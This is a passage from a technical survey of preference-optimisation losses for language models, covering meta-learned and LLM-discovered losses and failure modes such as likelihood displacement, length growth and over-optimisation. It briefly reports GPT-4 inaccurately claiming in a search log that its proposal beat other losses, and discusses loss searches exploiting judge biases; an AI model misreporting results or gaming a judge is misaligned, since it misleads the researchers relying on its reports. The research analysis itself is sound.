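If the choice of loss changes win rate by about one point, as the comparison of 20 DPO variants estimated, finding a better loss by trial and error requires detecting very small differences many times. Each trial on a language model requires a training run and evaluation by a noisy judge. Some researchers therefore develop losses in settings where training takes little compute and a program can calculate the true reward, then try them on language models. Others have a program search for losses directly on language models, using a judge's score as the target.

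### A robot that must not use one leg

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, took the first route with simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. An expanded version appeared as *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2025). In the main task, a four-legged robot that already walks well must learn to walk without using its fourth leg. This resembles fine-tuning, where a capable model has to change how it behaves. Under the new rule, the original walker earns a reward of 1,700, while an agent trained for the task earns 3,900. In a second task, Hopper, a robot learns to move from scratch, and the expert it learns from earns 2,100.

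Each preference pair holds two recorded runs that begin in the same state, usually one from a better agent and one from a worse agent. A program computes both rewards and randomly selects the preferred run, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. At its most reliable setting, it selects a run with a reward of 2,100 over one with a reward of 1,800 in 95% of cases.

Alfano and colleagues then damaged the data in controlled ways. They flipped a fixed share of the labels in the noisy sets. In the mixed-quality sets, a quarter of the pairs contained two good runs and another quarter contained two poor ones, so some of the chosen runs were poor. After training, the agents walked in the simulator, which measured their true reward. Every figure below is an average over 25 trained agents.

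### Which baselines failed on which data

The comparison covers eight existing methods, three of which have not come up so far. CPO adds a supervised term to a logistic loss that uses no reference model. RRHF adds a supervised term to a length-averaged hinge loss. R-DPO is DPO with a correction for length. The last row shows supervised training on the chosen runs alone.

| Method | Walker, clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Hopper, clean | Hopper, mixed quality | Hopper, 10% flipped |
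|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 2,530 | 1,519 | 1,796 | 458 | 693 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 3,162 | 2,392 | 1,133 | 2,049 | 1,606 | 739 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,314 | 118 | −3,828 | 2,027 | 1,460 | 1,794 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,967 | 2,427 | 2,000 | 2,078 | 1,078 | 1,813 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,841 | 2,359 | 1,953 | 2,022 | 1,039 | 1,710 |
| SLiC | 3,255 | 2,329 | 1,964 | 1,135 | – | – | – |
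| R-DPO | 2,606 | 2,099 | 1,740 | 1,667 | – | – | – |
| RRHF | 2,789 | 1,730 | 749 | 330 | – | – | – |
| Supervised only | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,345 | 2,049 | – | – | – |

SimPO has the highest score on clean walker data, but its score collapses when 20% or more of the labels are wrong. With 30% of the labels flipped, no preference method does better than imitating the chosen runs. CPO and ORPO, which include a supervised term, come closest. RRHF also includes one but does badly, so a supervised term isn't enough by itself.

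The ranking also changes from one robot to the other, so it may not carry over to language models. With 10% of labels flipped, IPO is the best of the eight on the walker but loses almost two thirds of its reward on Hopper, where SimPO loses very little. On mixed-quality Hopper data, DPO earns far less than the 900 earned by the poor agent that supplied the bad runs. Alfano and colleagues write that only SimPO clearly beats that agent, but in their table IPO beats it by more than SimPO does.

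Some of these differences may come from tuning. Alfano and colleagues tuned each method's own settings, such as β, for each dataset, but they list a single learning rate for all methods. KTO, which they added in a later comparison, scored between 1,442 and 1,551 at every noise level, close to the untrained walker's 1,700. Those scores are consistent with an agent that had hardly learned anything, which could happen with a shared learning rate because KTO usually needs a higher one than DPO.

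### A family of losses that a program can search

To search for something better, Alfano and colleagues defined a family called mirror preference optimisation (MPO). It replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a Bregman divergence, a general class of distance measures, each built from a convex function called a mirror map. In their construction, one increasing function $m$ determines the whole penalty. Solving for the reward as in DPO's derivation gives

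$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[m(\pi^*(y|x))-m(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))\big]+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The constant again cancels within a pair, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m(\pi_\theta(y_w))-m(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w))-m(\pi_\theta(y_l))+m(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

Setting $m=\log$ gives DPO. The f-DPO family transforms the ratio of the two models' probabilities, whereas MPO transforms each probability separately and then takes the difference.

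A one-stage version assumes a uniform reference model, so that its terms cancel, and adds a supervised term with its own increasing function $s$:

$$-s(\pi_\theta(y_w))-\lambda\log\sigma\big(m(\pi_\theta(y_w))-m(\pi_\theta(y_l))\big)$$

Setting $s=\log$ and $m$ to the log odds gives ORPO. The expanded version of the work also lets the search replace log σ with a free function $g$.

In the search, $s$ and $m$ are small neural networks with one hidden layer, constrained so that their outputs can only rise with their inputs. An evolution strategy then improves their parameters without differentiating through the training run:

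1. It adds random noise to the parameters, and also subtracts it, to make 256 slightly different losses.
2. It trains an agent with each loss and measures the reward the agent earns in the simulator.
3. It moves the parameters towards the perturbations that earned more, and repeats.

The search on the walker ran for 256 generations and required training about 65,000 agents to discover one loss. A preference-training run on a 7-billion-parameter language model takes roughly half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so the same search would take nearly four years on that hardware.

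### What the discovered losses do differently

Changing the divergence made very little difference. With log σ fixed, Alfano and colleagues found no Bregman divergence better than KL, and the two-stage loss they evolved on noisy data stayed within about 110 points of DPO at every noise level. Changing $g$ produced the big gains. A one-stage loss evolved on data with 30% of labels flipped earned a reward of 3,417 on such data, against about 2,000 for the best baselines, and 3,931 on clean data. The search had selected this loss for its reward on this robot, so the figures show what is attainable there but are little evidence about other tasks. Specialisation can also hurt performance. A loss evolved on mixed-quality data, with log σ fixed, fell to −3,967 when 30% of labels were wrong.

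Alfano and colleagues publish simplified formulas for two of the losses with a free $g$. Let Δ be the log-probability of the chosen run minus that of the rejected one. The formula for mixed-quality data, written as a quantity to maximise, is

$$0.82\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+1.7\,\Delta+0.33\,\Delta^2+0.36\,\Delta^3$$

The slope of the discovered loss with respect to Δ is 1.7 at Δ = 0 and about 13 at Δ = 3. For the logistic loss with β = 1, the size of the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the same range. On pairs that the model already ranks correctly, the discovered loss keeps widening the gap, while the logistic loss does so more and more weakly and the hinge loss stops. In a later version of the work, Alfano and colleagues describe this early stopping as a common shortcoming of existing methods.

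A short calculation suggests why the choice of loss matters when labels are wrong. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and the model separates good runs from bad by a margin of 3. Under the logistic loss, the correct labels push the margin up with strength 0.7 × 0.047 ≈ 0.03, while the flipped ones push it down with strength 0.3 × 0.953 ≈ 0.29. Training therefore shrinks the margin to 0.85. With a loss of constant slope, the correct labels push with strength 0.7 and the flipped ones with 0.3, so the margin keeps growing.

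A loss that doesn't weaken on correctly ranked pairs is risky, because the model can widen the gap between the two answers by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Alfano and colleagues therefore wrote by hand a simple loss, CoLPO, that doesn't weaken on these pairs but stops training from lowering the probability of the chosen answer.

Some of the evolved losses are also temporally aware, meaning that they change during training because their networks receive the current stage of training as a second input. TA-MPO is the temporally aware form of MPO. On mixed-quality Hopper data, ORPO scored 975, a fixed evolved loss 1,099 and a temporally aware one 2,032. The temporally aware loss makes only tiny updates towards chosen runs to which the model assigns low probability, which are probably the poor ones. On mixed-quality Walker data, however, the fixed loss did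 better (3,485 against 3,251).

### From the walker to a language model

In the 2024 version of the work, Alfano and colleagues took a fixed loss evolved on the mixed-quality walker data and used it directly to train Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. To imitate mixed quality, they replaced a random half of the answers in a public set of about 7,000 preference pairs with answers from the smaller Gemma 2B. The model trained with the new loss reached 62% accuracy on the test set, compared with 57% for the model trained with ORPO. On AlpacaEval, where a judge scores answers to roughly 800 instructions, the new model won 53% of direct comparisons with the ORPO model.

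The paper reports no standard error for that win rate. With 800 prompts it is about 1.8 points, so 53% is within two standard errors of a tie, before allowing for variation between training runs. The only baseline was ORPO with default settings. The transfer between robots was more convincing. On mixed-quality Hopper data, the walker's loss scored 1,735, far more than the fixed loss evolved on Hopper itself. That is encouraging for the walker's loss, but it also means the search on Hopper did not find a much better solution that existed.

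The fixed losses evolved with a free $g$ were the strongest on the walker but did poorly on language models in the later experiments. CoLPO carries over only the diagnosis, and Alfano and colleagues report that it significantly improves on existing methods on a language model. An explanation of why a loss fails on noisy labels is more likely to hold in other settings than coefficients such as 0.33 and 0.36, which depend on the typical size of Δ for one robot.

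### DiscoPOP: a language model writes the loss

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched on a language model from the start. They gave GPT-4 the code and scores of four known losses and asked for a new one. GPT-4 returned a short rationale, a name and a Python function. If the function passed a basic test, a script used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same public set of 7,000 pairs, with β = 0.05 and all other settings fixed. The trained model then answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, and the average score was added to the prompt for the next proposal. They evaluated about 100 losses this way.

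The one they named DiscoPOP blends the logistic and exponential losses:

$$f(\beta\rho)=\big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})+\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

The logistic part dominates when the margin is strongly negative, and the exponential part dominates when it is strongly positive. GPT-4's original code computed the weight from ρ without β, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss. Lu and colleagues later added τ to fix this.

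The loss isn't convex where the weight shifts from one part to the other. At β = 0.05, it rises from a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 to a local maximum at ρ = 1.44. Training starts at ρ = 0, where the slope is about +0.04, so the first updates push the margin the wrong way. This breaks the condition that Tang and colleagues set for any such loss. Lu and colleagues suggest that the odd shape might help by adding randomness or a kind of curriculum.

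In a test where GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, 92% of the training pairs ended up beyond the local maximum. The local maximum lies at ρ = 0.072/β, so pairs must move further to pass it when β is smaller. It is at 1.44 when β = 0.05 and at 7.2 when β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. At β of 2.5 and above, training collapsed.

### How much the search score can tell

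DiscoPOP scored 7.916 on MT-Bench in the search, and DPO scored 7.888. Across 160 graded answers, that lead amounts to four or five points out of a possible 1,600. The official release of the DPO model, trained with the same DPO loss, scored 7.810.

The published search log shows the noise even more clearly. GPT-4's first proposal was DPO with 0.1 subtracted from ρ. At β = 0.05, this shifts the input to the logistic function by only 0.005, so the loss is almost identical to DPO. Yet it scored 7.709, which is 0.18 below DPO, a difference twice as large as the lead of the best loss in the search. (GPT-4 wrongly stated in its next rationale that this proposal had beaten the hinge and IPO losses.) With one training run per candidate and differences this small, the best of the 100 losses may have won mostly by luck.

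The held-out results fit that suspicion. Lu and colleagues tested seven discovered losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with another model's.

| Loss | MT-Bench in the search | Win rate against GPT-4 | Length-controlled | Length-controlled, against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% ± 1.0 | 12.8% ± 0.7 | 63.3% ± 0.3 |
| DPO, official release | 7.810 | 12.0% ± 1.0 | 14.7% ± 0.7 | 59.9% ± 0.4 |
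| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% ± 0.9 | 11.4% ± 0.6 | 54.4% ± 0.4 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% ± 1.0 | 14.9% ± 0.7 | 64.1% ± 0.3 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6% ± 1.1 | 15.6% ± 0.7 | 64.4% ± 0.3 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% ± 1.0 | 14.8% ± 0.7 | 65.2% ± 0.3 |

DBAQL scored highest in the search but did worse than DPO here. Across the seven discovered losses, the rank correlation between the search score and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 is only 0.14. DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven in the search. Lu and colleagues singled it out for its unusual shape and its results on the held-out tasks, so those tasks are no longer an independent test of it.

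DiscoPOP leads DPO by 2.0 points in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, about the same as the 1.9-point difference between the two DPO models. On summaries of Reddit posts, DiscoPOP and DPO did about equally well, with win rates of 87.6% and 88.3% against human-written summaries. PADLL did about as well as DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval and is much simpler. Apart from a constant factor, it is DPO with the loss halved on pairs whose margin is negative. If anything carried over from this search, it is more likely the idea of giving less weight to such pairs, some of which are mislabelled, than DiscoPOP's formula.

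When a judge's score is the target, the search can select a loss that makes answers longer or more confident because the judge scores such answers higher, whether or not they are better. The robot experiments avoid this problem. GPT-4 models graded both the search and the tests on dialogue and summaries, so a bias that these models share would look like successful transfer. The film-review test used a sentiment classifier instead of a judge, and there DiscoPOP got a higher reward than DPO at β from 0.025 to 0.1. This is the best evidence that its gains don't depend entirely on GPT-4's biases, although writing positive reviews with GPT-2 is a narrow task.

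### Known costs and a check on direction

In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by having a language model propose losses and scoring them with an exact measure of solution quality. Their models solve routing and scheduling problems, so a program can compute the length of a route or the duration of a schedule. Before any training, each proposed loss must pass a check that swapping the preferred and less preferred solutions reverses the direction of the update. A loss shaped like DiscoPOP at β = 0.05 would fail this check at margins between about 1.4 and 2.4. The researchers then briefly train two models with each loss that passes, one from scratch and one from a partly trained checkpoint, to avoid selecting losses that only speed up early training.

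The discovered losses beat the hand-designed preference losses in all twelve settings, including some with problem sizes not used in the search. Routes through 1,000 cities were 9.4% longer than optimal with a discovered loss and 10.6% longer with the best hand-designed loss, although the search had used only 100 cities.

Gu and colleagues ran a separate search for each type of problem, because a loss that works well on one type can do poorly on another. One hand-designed loss came within 0.2% of the optimum on 100-city routes but produced job-shop schedules 37% longer than a standard solver's. The loss discovered for routing can't be used for language models without changes, because it depends on how much shorter one route is than the other, and an ordinary preference pair records only which answer was preferred.

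## How the baseline methods fail and how to notice

Papers usually compare a new loss with DPO, IPO or SimPO. These baselines can fail while their training loss falls steadily, because the loss depends only on a margin between two stored answers, not on how likely either answer is on its own or what else the model might write. Most of the failures affect some other quantity that is easy to record during training.

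### The chosen answer becomes less likely

For the pair used so far, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −54. The last row below shows what can happen if training continues.

| | Chosen | Rejected | ρ | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −54 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The earlier example | −40 | −55 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Both answers fall | −46 | −64 | 6 | 0.44 |

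The model in the last row has the lowest loss of the three, but it is about 55 times ($e^4$) less likely to write the chosen answer than it was before training. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers have become more likely, and the loss has no term for them.

During training, the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers can both go down. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

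Their simplest experiment used one-token answers and a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each of three models with DPO to prefer one token to another. The preferred token always lost probability at some point in training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. Earlier work had attributed the effect to long answers, conflicting training examples or the supervised stage. None of these is necessary, since the effect appeared with one-token answers to a single prompt, even without the supervised stage.

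Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of a hidden state and that token's vector. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). A step of (−1, −1), the difference between the first two, changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but only the score of "Yes" has increased. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps "No", so displacement isn't inevitable. According to Razin and colleagues' analysis, displacement gets worse as the two answers become more similar.

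For longer answers they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h^l_k$ is its counterpart for the rejected answer. Computing the CHES score takes one pass over the data and no training. Models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points of the CHES ranking. Sets with higher scores always produced a larger drop in the probability of the chosen answers, while the lowest-scoring sets raised it.

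The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when refusals are marked as chosen. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers each to a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as chosen, and trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. The share of prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal to favour a similar one. Each model was trained on answers it had generated itself, so using on-policy data does not prevent the problem.

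Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the rate less. However, filtering requires discarding most of the data, because the refusal rate dropped again when the filter kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

Pal and colleagues had earlier proposed a different repair, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from ρ whenever the chosen answer falls below its reference probability:

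$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

In the last row of the table above, the bracket becomes 6 − 4λ. If λ is above 1.5, the loss is higher than before training, so the model can't reduce it this way. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, recommends the method particularly for pairs that differ by only a few edits. Pal and colleagues saw such pairs as the main cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation on UltraFeedback and found that edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement. But UltraFeedback may contain few near-identical pairs, so the explanation could still hold for data such as mathematical solutions with one wrong step.

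A fall in the probability of the chosen answers is not always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the supervised stage often trains on the chosen answers, which then resemble samples from the reference model. The average of $\log\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over such samples is the negative of a KL divergence, so it must fall as soon as the model moves away from the reference. In their experiments, win rates improved at first as this average fell and got worse only later. Such a fall is riskier in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO harmed mathematical reasoning and notes that only a few answers to a mathematics problem are correct. If a correct solution loses probability, a wrong one is therefore likely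 to gain it.

It helps to log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately on held-out pairs, and to check whether sampled answers share the traits common to the chosen answers, such as being refusals or being correct. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the loss's KL penalty that resist displacement by construction.

### Near-unanimous preferences leave the margin without a limit

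Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO was that a unanimous preference has no finite optimal margin, whatever the value of β. A formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, shows how quickly the trouble starts. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the chosen answer, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

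At β = 0.1, 80% agreement multiplies the reference model's odds by about a million, and 99% agreement by about $10^{20}$. Some datasets are nearly unanimous by construction, such as the Olmo 3 pairs that match a large model's answers with a small one's.

In a real run the margin grows more and more slowly, because the slope of the loss shrinks as ρ grows. If each step moves the margin in proportion to that slope, βρ eventually grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the length of training then adds about 0.7 to βρ, or 7 to ρ at β = 0.1, and the margin never levels off.

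*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) describes such a run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Most of the 549 training pairs matched a detailed answer about a company filing with a shortened copy that lacked its figures and dates, so the model could easily tell them apart. The loss was DPO on log-probabilities averaged per token, with β = 0.5 and a supervised term on the chosen answers. After 180 steps, βρ had reached about 7, a difference of 14 in log-probability per token. The log-probabilities of the chosen answers had barely changed. More than 96% of the margin came from the rejected answers, whose probability per token had fallen by a factor of about a million.

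Yuan then tested the model on three kinds of task with fixed right answers, repeating the whole run with eight random seeds. Accuracy barely changed at extracting fields from a filing (−0.55 points) and fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls. At sorting questions into five categories, it fell by 30 points, mostly while βρ was between 1 and 3. The preference pairs contained no examples of the sorting or extraction tasks, but the extraction test questions drew on many of the same companies and filing sections as the pairs. These results show that holding the chosen answers steady isn't enough to protect other abilities. Because every run included the supervised term, they can't establish whether the large margin caused the damage.

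IPO's finite target is the best-known fix. A simpler one is to treat each label as, say, 90% certain, which puts the optimum of the logistic loss at βρ = log 9, or about 2.2. Neither controls the probabilities of the two answers, only the ratio between them, a criticism that *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes of IPO. With a target of 5, IPO's loss is zero if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected answer's stays the same, but also if they fall by 100 and 105 respectively. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

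The distribution of βρ on training and held-out pairs shows whether the margin is still growing and whether the growth carries over to new pairs. The numerical precision has to be the same for every measurement. In Yuan's runs, the margin was about 7 with the 4-bit weights used in training and about 3 with the 16-bit base model.

### Answers grow longer than the data warrant

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models with DPO on two public datasets in which the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and their answers were longer when β was smaller.

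The data's preference for longer answers is far too weak to explain this directly. Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, which is β times an answer's log-ratio. Length had little or no correlation with this reward on answers from the dataset, but it explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on answers the trained model had written. The model had extended a slight tendency in the data to lengths the data didn't cover, and nothing in offline training could correct this.

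To repair this, they subtract α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat DPO's derivation, which gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

Alfano and colleagues included this loss, R-DPO, among their baselines. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside σ. At the start of training, such a pair has a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27 instead of 0.5, while a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won.

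At the same β, the correction shortened the answers without significantly changing the win rate. Even at a low β, corrected models wrote answers no longer than those from plain DPO models at β = 0.5, and GPT-4 preferred the corrected models' answers more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

Length may also explain why DPO often seems to finish learning early. In Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence increased. The length-corrected run improved steadily for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. The judge's bias toward longer answers probably contributed to the early peak.

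Later work has made answers shorter still. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts the extra tokens of longer answers and reports answers 10–40% shorter with better results. But answer length still affects comparisons with DPO. In Sun (2026), *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, a DPO version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote answers 8% longer than the SimPO version. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it led the SimPO version by 4 points in raw win rate but trailed it by 6 points in length-controlled win rate.

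A useful log includes the mean and median length of sampled answers at every checkpoint, along with the lengths of the SFT model's answers and the chosen answers. Both comparisons matter because the SFT model may already write longer answers than those in the data.

### Quality peaks and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model, true quality first improves and then deteriorates while the measured reward keeps rising, an effect they called over-optimization. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Tang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in quality with all six of their losses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues examined over-optimization on a larger scale.

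"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" describes training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four checkpoints during the single epoch of training and again at the end. With every loss, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then declined. Most runs with a weak constraint (small β) peaked after only a quarter of the epoch. Evaluating only the last checkpoint of those runs would have measured a model that had been getting worse for most of its training.

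The smallest models declined almost at once and moved furthest from the reference model. The largest declined less, and with IPO hardly at all. At the same β, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than the other two losses. A β that suits one model size or loss may therefore push another well past its peak. These models were weak even by 2024 standards. The trend with size suggests that larger models decline less, but these experiments can't show how much less.

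Training statistics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive ρ had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and the win rate. The length correction didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Yuan cites a 2026 experiment by Pollanen with a Llama model on logic tasks, in which runs with larger margins produced worse reasoning across a range of β, with a correlation of −0.91.

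It is best to log the KL divergence from the reference model, estimated on the trained model's answers to held-out prompts. The KL alone doesn't show where the win rate peaks, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing the checkpoint by its win rate. This takes several rounds of judging on prompts that aren't in the final test.

### Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly

A model trained with DPO can still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, although the method's name and loss suggest otherwise. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is more likely, and found it below 60% for a range of published preference-tuned models on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token. If training had reached its optimum on the raters' true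 preferences, these figures would have been close to 100% for most values of β.

Training software often logs reward accuracy simply as "accuracy", which makes it easy to confuse with ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy counts the pairs with ρ above zero, meaning that the model has shifted towards the chosen answer. The model ranks a pair correctly only if ρ exceeds the reference model's initial preference for the rejected answer, $c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)$. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.26 if $c=12$, and to 0.007 if $c=50$. The log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by that much, and the hardest pairs in their data were much longer than the easy ones.

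In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained for five epochs on Anthropic's dialogues. When the validation loss was lowest, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Low ranking accuracy is weak evidence that a model is bad. Total log-probability favours short answers, and chosen answers are usually longer, so even a good model can score below 50%. A model can also rank two stored answers well and still write poor ones. In the same Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and even the test loss kept improving. Low ranking accuracy is still good evidence against a claim that DPO has taught the model to prefer the chosen answers.

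Chen and colleagues suggest stronger reference models and fresh on-policy pairs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) is also motivated by DPO's dependence on the SFT model and proposes training in two nested stages. Sun's method, DPOP, adds a penalty to the loss for the answer that the reference model would have given, but only on wrongly ranked pairs. Other papers use the same abbreviation for DPO-Positive. Sun's length-controlled win rates beat the best baseline by 2.3 points on a Llama model and 3.3 on Gemma. However, Sun picked the settings by their scores on the same benchmark and doesn't report how many rankings the method corrected.

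### Probability drifts to answers outside the data

The three-answer example adapted from Azar and colleagues showed that a policy can minimise an offline loss while almost always giving an answer no rater has seen. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme version in which the reference model never gives that answer. A policy that gives it 90% of the time still minimises DPO's loss, but RLHF rules that policy out because the KL penalty on it would be infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the example shows only what DPO's loss permits.

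Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts, eight answers and only a few preference pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the training data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers rare, even though its reward model also overrated some of them, because it applied its KL penalty to answers the network generated during training. Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar test, training a small recurrent network to imitate one sequence and then training it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair.

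Two explanations partly account for where the probability goes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer dominates the loss, which can approach its minimum as that answer becomes ever less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. If both answers lose probability on average, the lost probability has to go to text outside the data. Ren and Sutherland, whose work Yuan discusses, found that lowering the probability of an unlikely token concentrates probability on the token that was already the most likely. That could produce repetitive text like the string of "when" in the original DPO experiments.

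Xu and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch between model and data using a real language model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on pairs that favoured safe answers, then used a separate model to rate the safety of its answers.

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% |
| Extra SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% |
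| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| Several rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

Extra supervised training on safe answers may explain part of the gain in the third row. The gains from removing pairs with two similar labels fit Razin and colleagues' results on refusals, which suggests that displacement and drift are often the same event. Displacement describes the answers that lose probability, and drift describes the answers that gain it. Both the stricter filter and the repeated rounds left the model much less helpful than PPO did.

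We can't log the probability of every unseen answer, but we can detect the drift by sampling from the trained model. We can track the share of sampled programs that run, or of sampled labels that are valid, and the average log-probability per token that the reference model assigns to the samples. If that average drops sharply, the trained model is writing text that the reference model would hardly ever write.

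### Failures without a reference model

SimPO, ORPO and similar methods save memory by dropping the reference model, but they also lose the information about where training started. Suppose a pair of 200-token answers is mislabelled, and the initial model correctly favours the "rejected" answer by 1 in log-probability per token. DPO measures only the change from that starting point, ρ, summed over the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in training falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once ρ reaches 22. For SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight falls to 0.1 only when the model favours the "chosen" answer by 1.6 per token, which is a change of 2.6 per token, or 520 over the whole answer. Training may never get that far, but the pair keeps pushing the model in the wrong direction for far longer. This may be why SimPO did so badly on the simulated walker once many labels were wrong.

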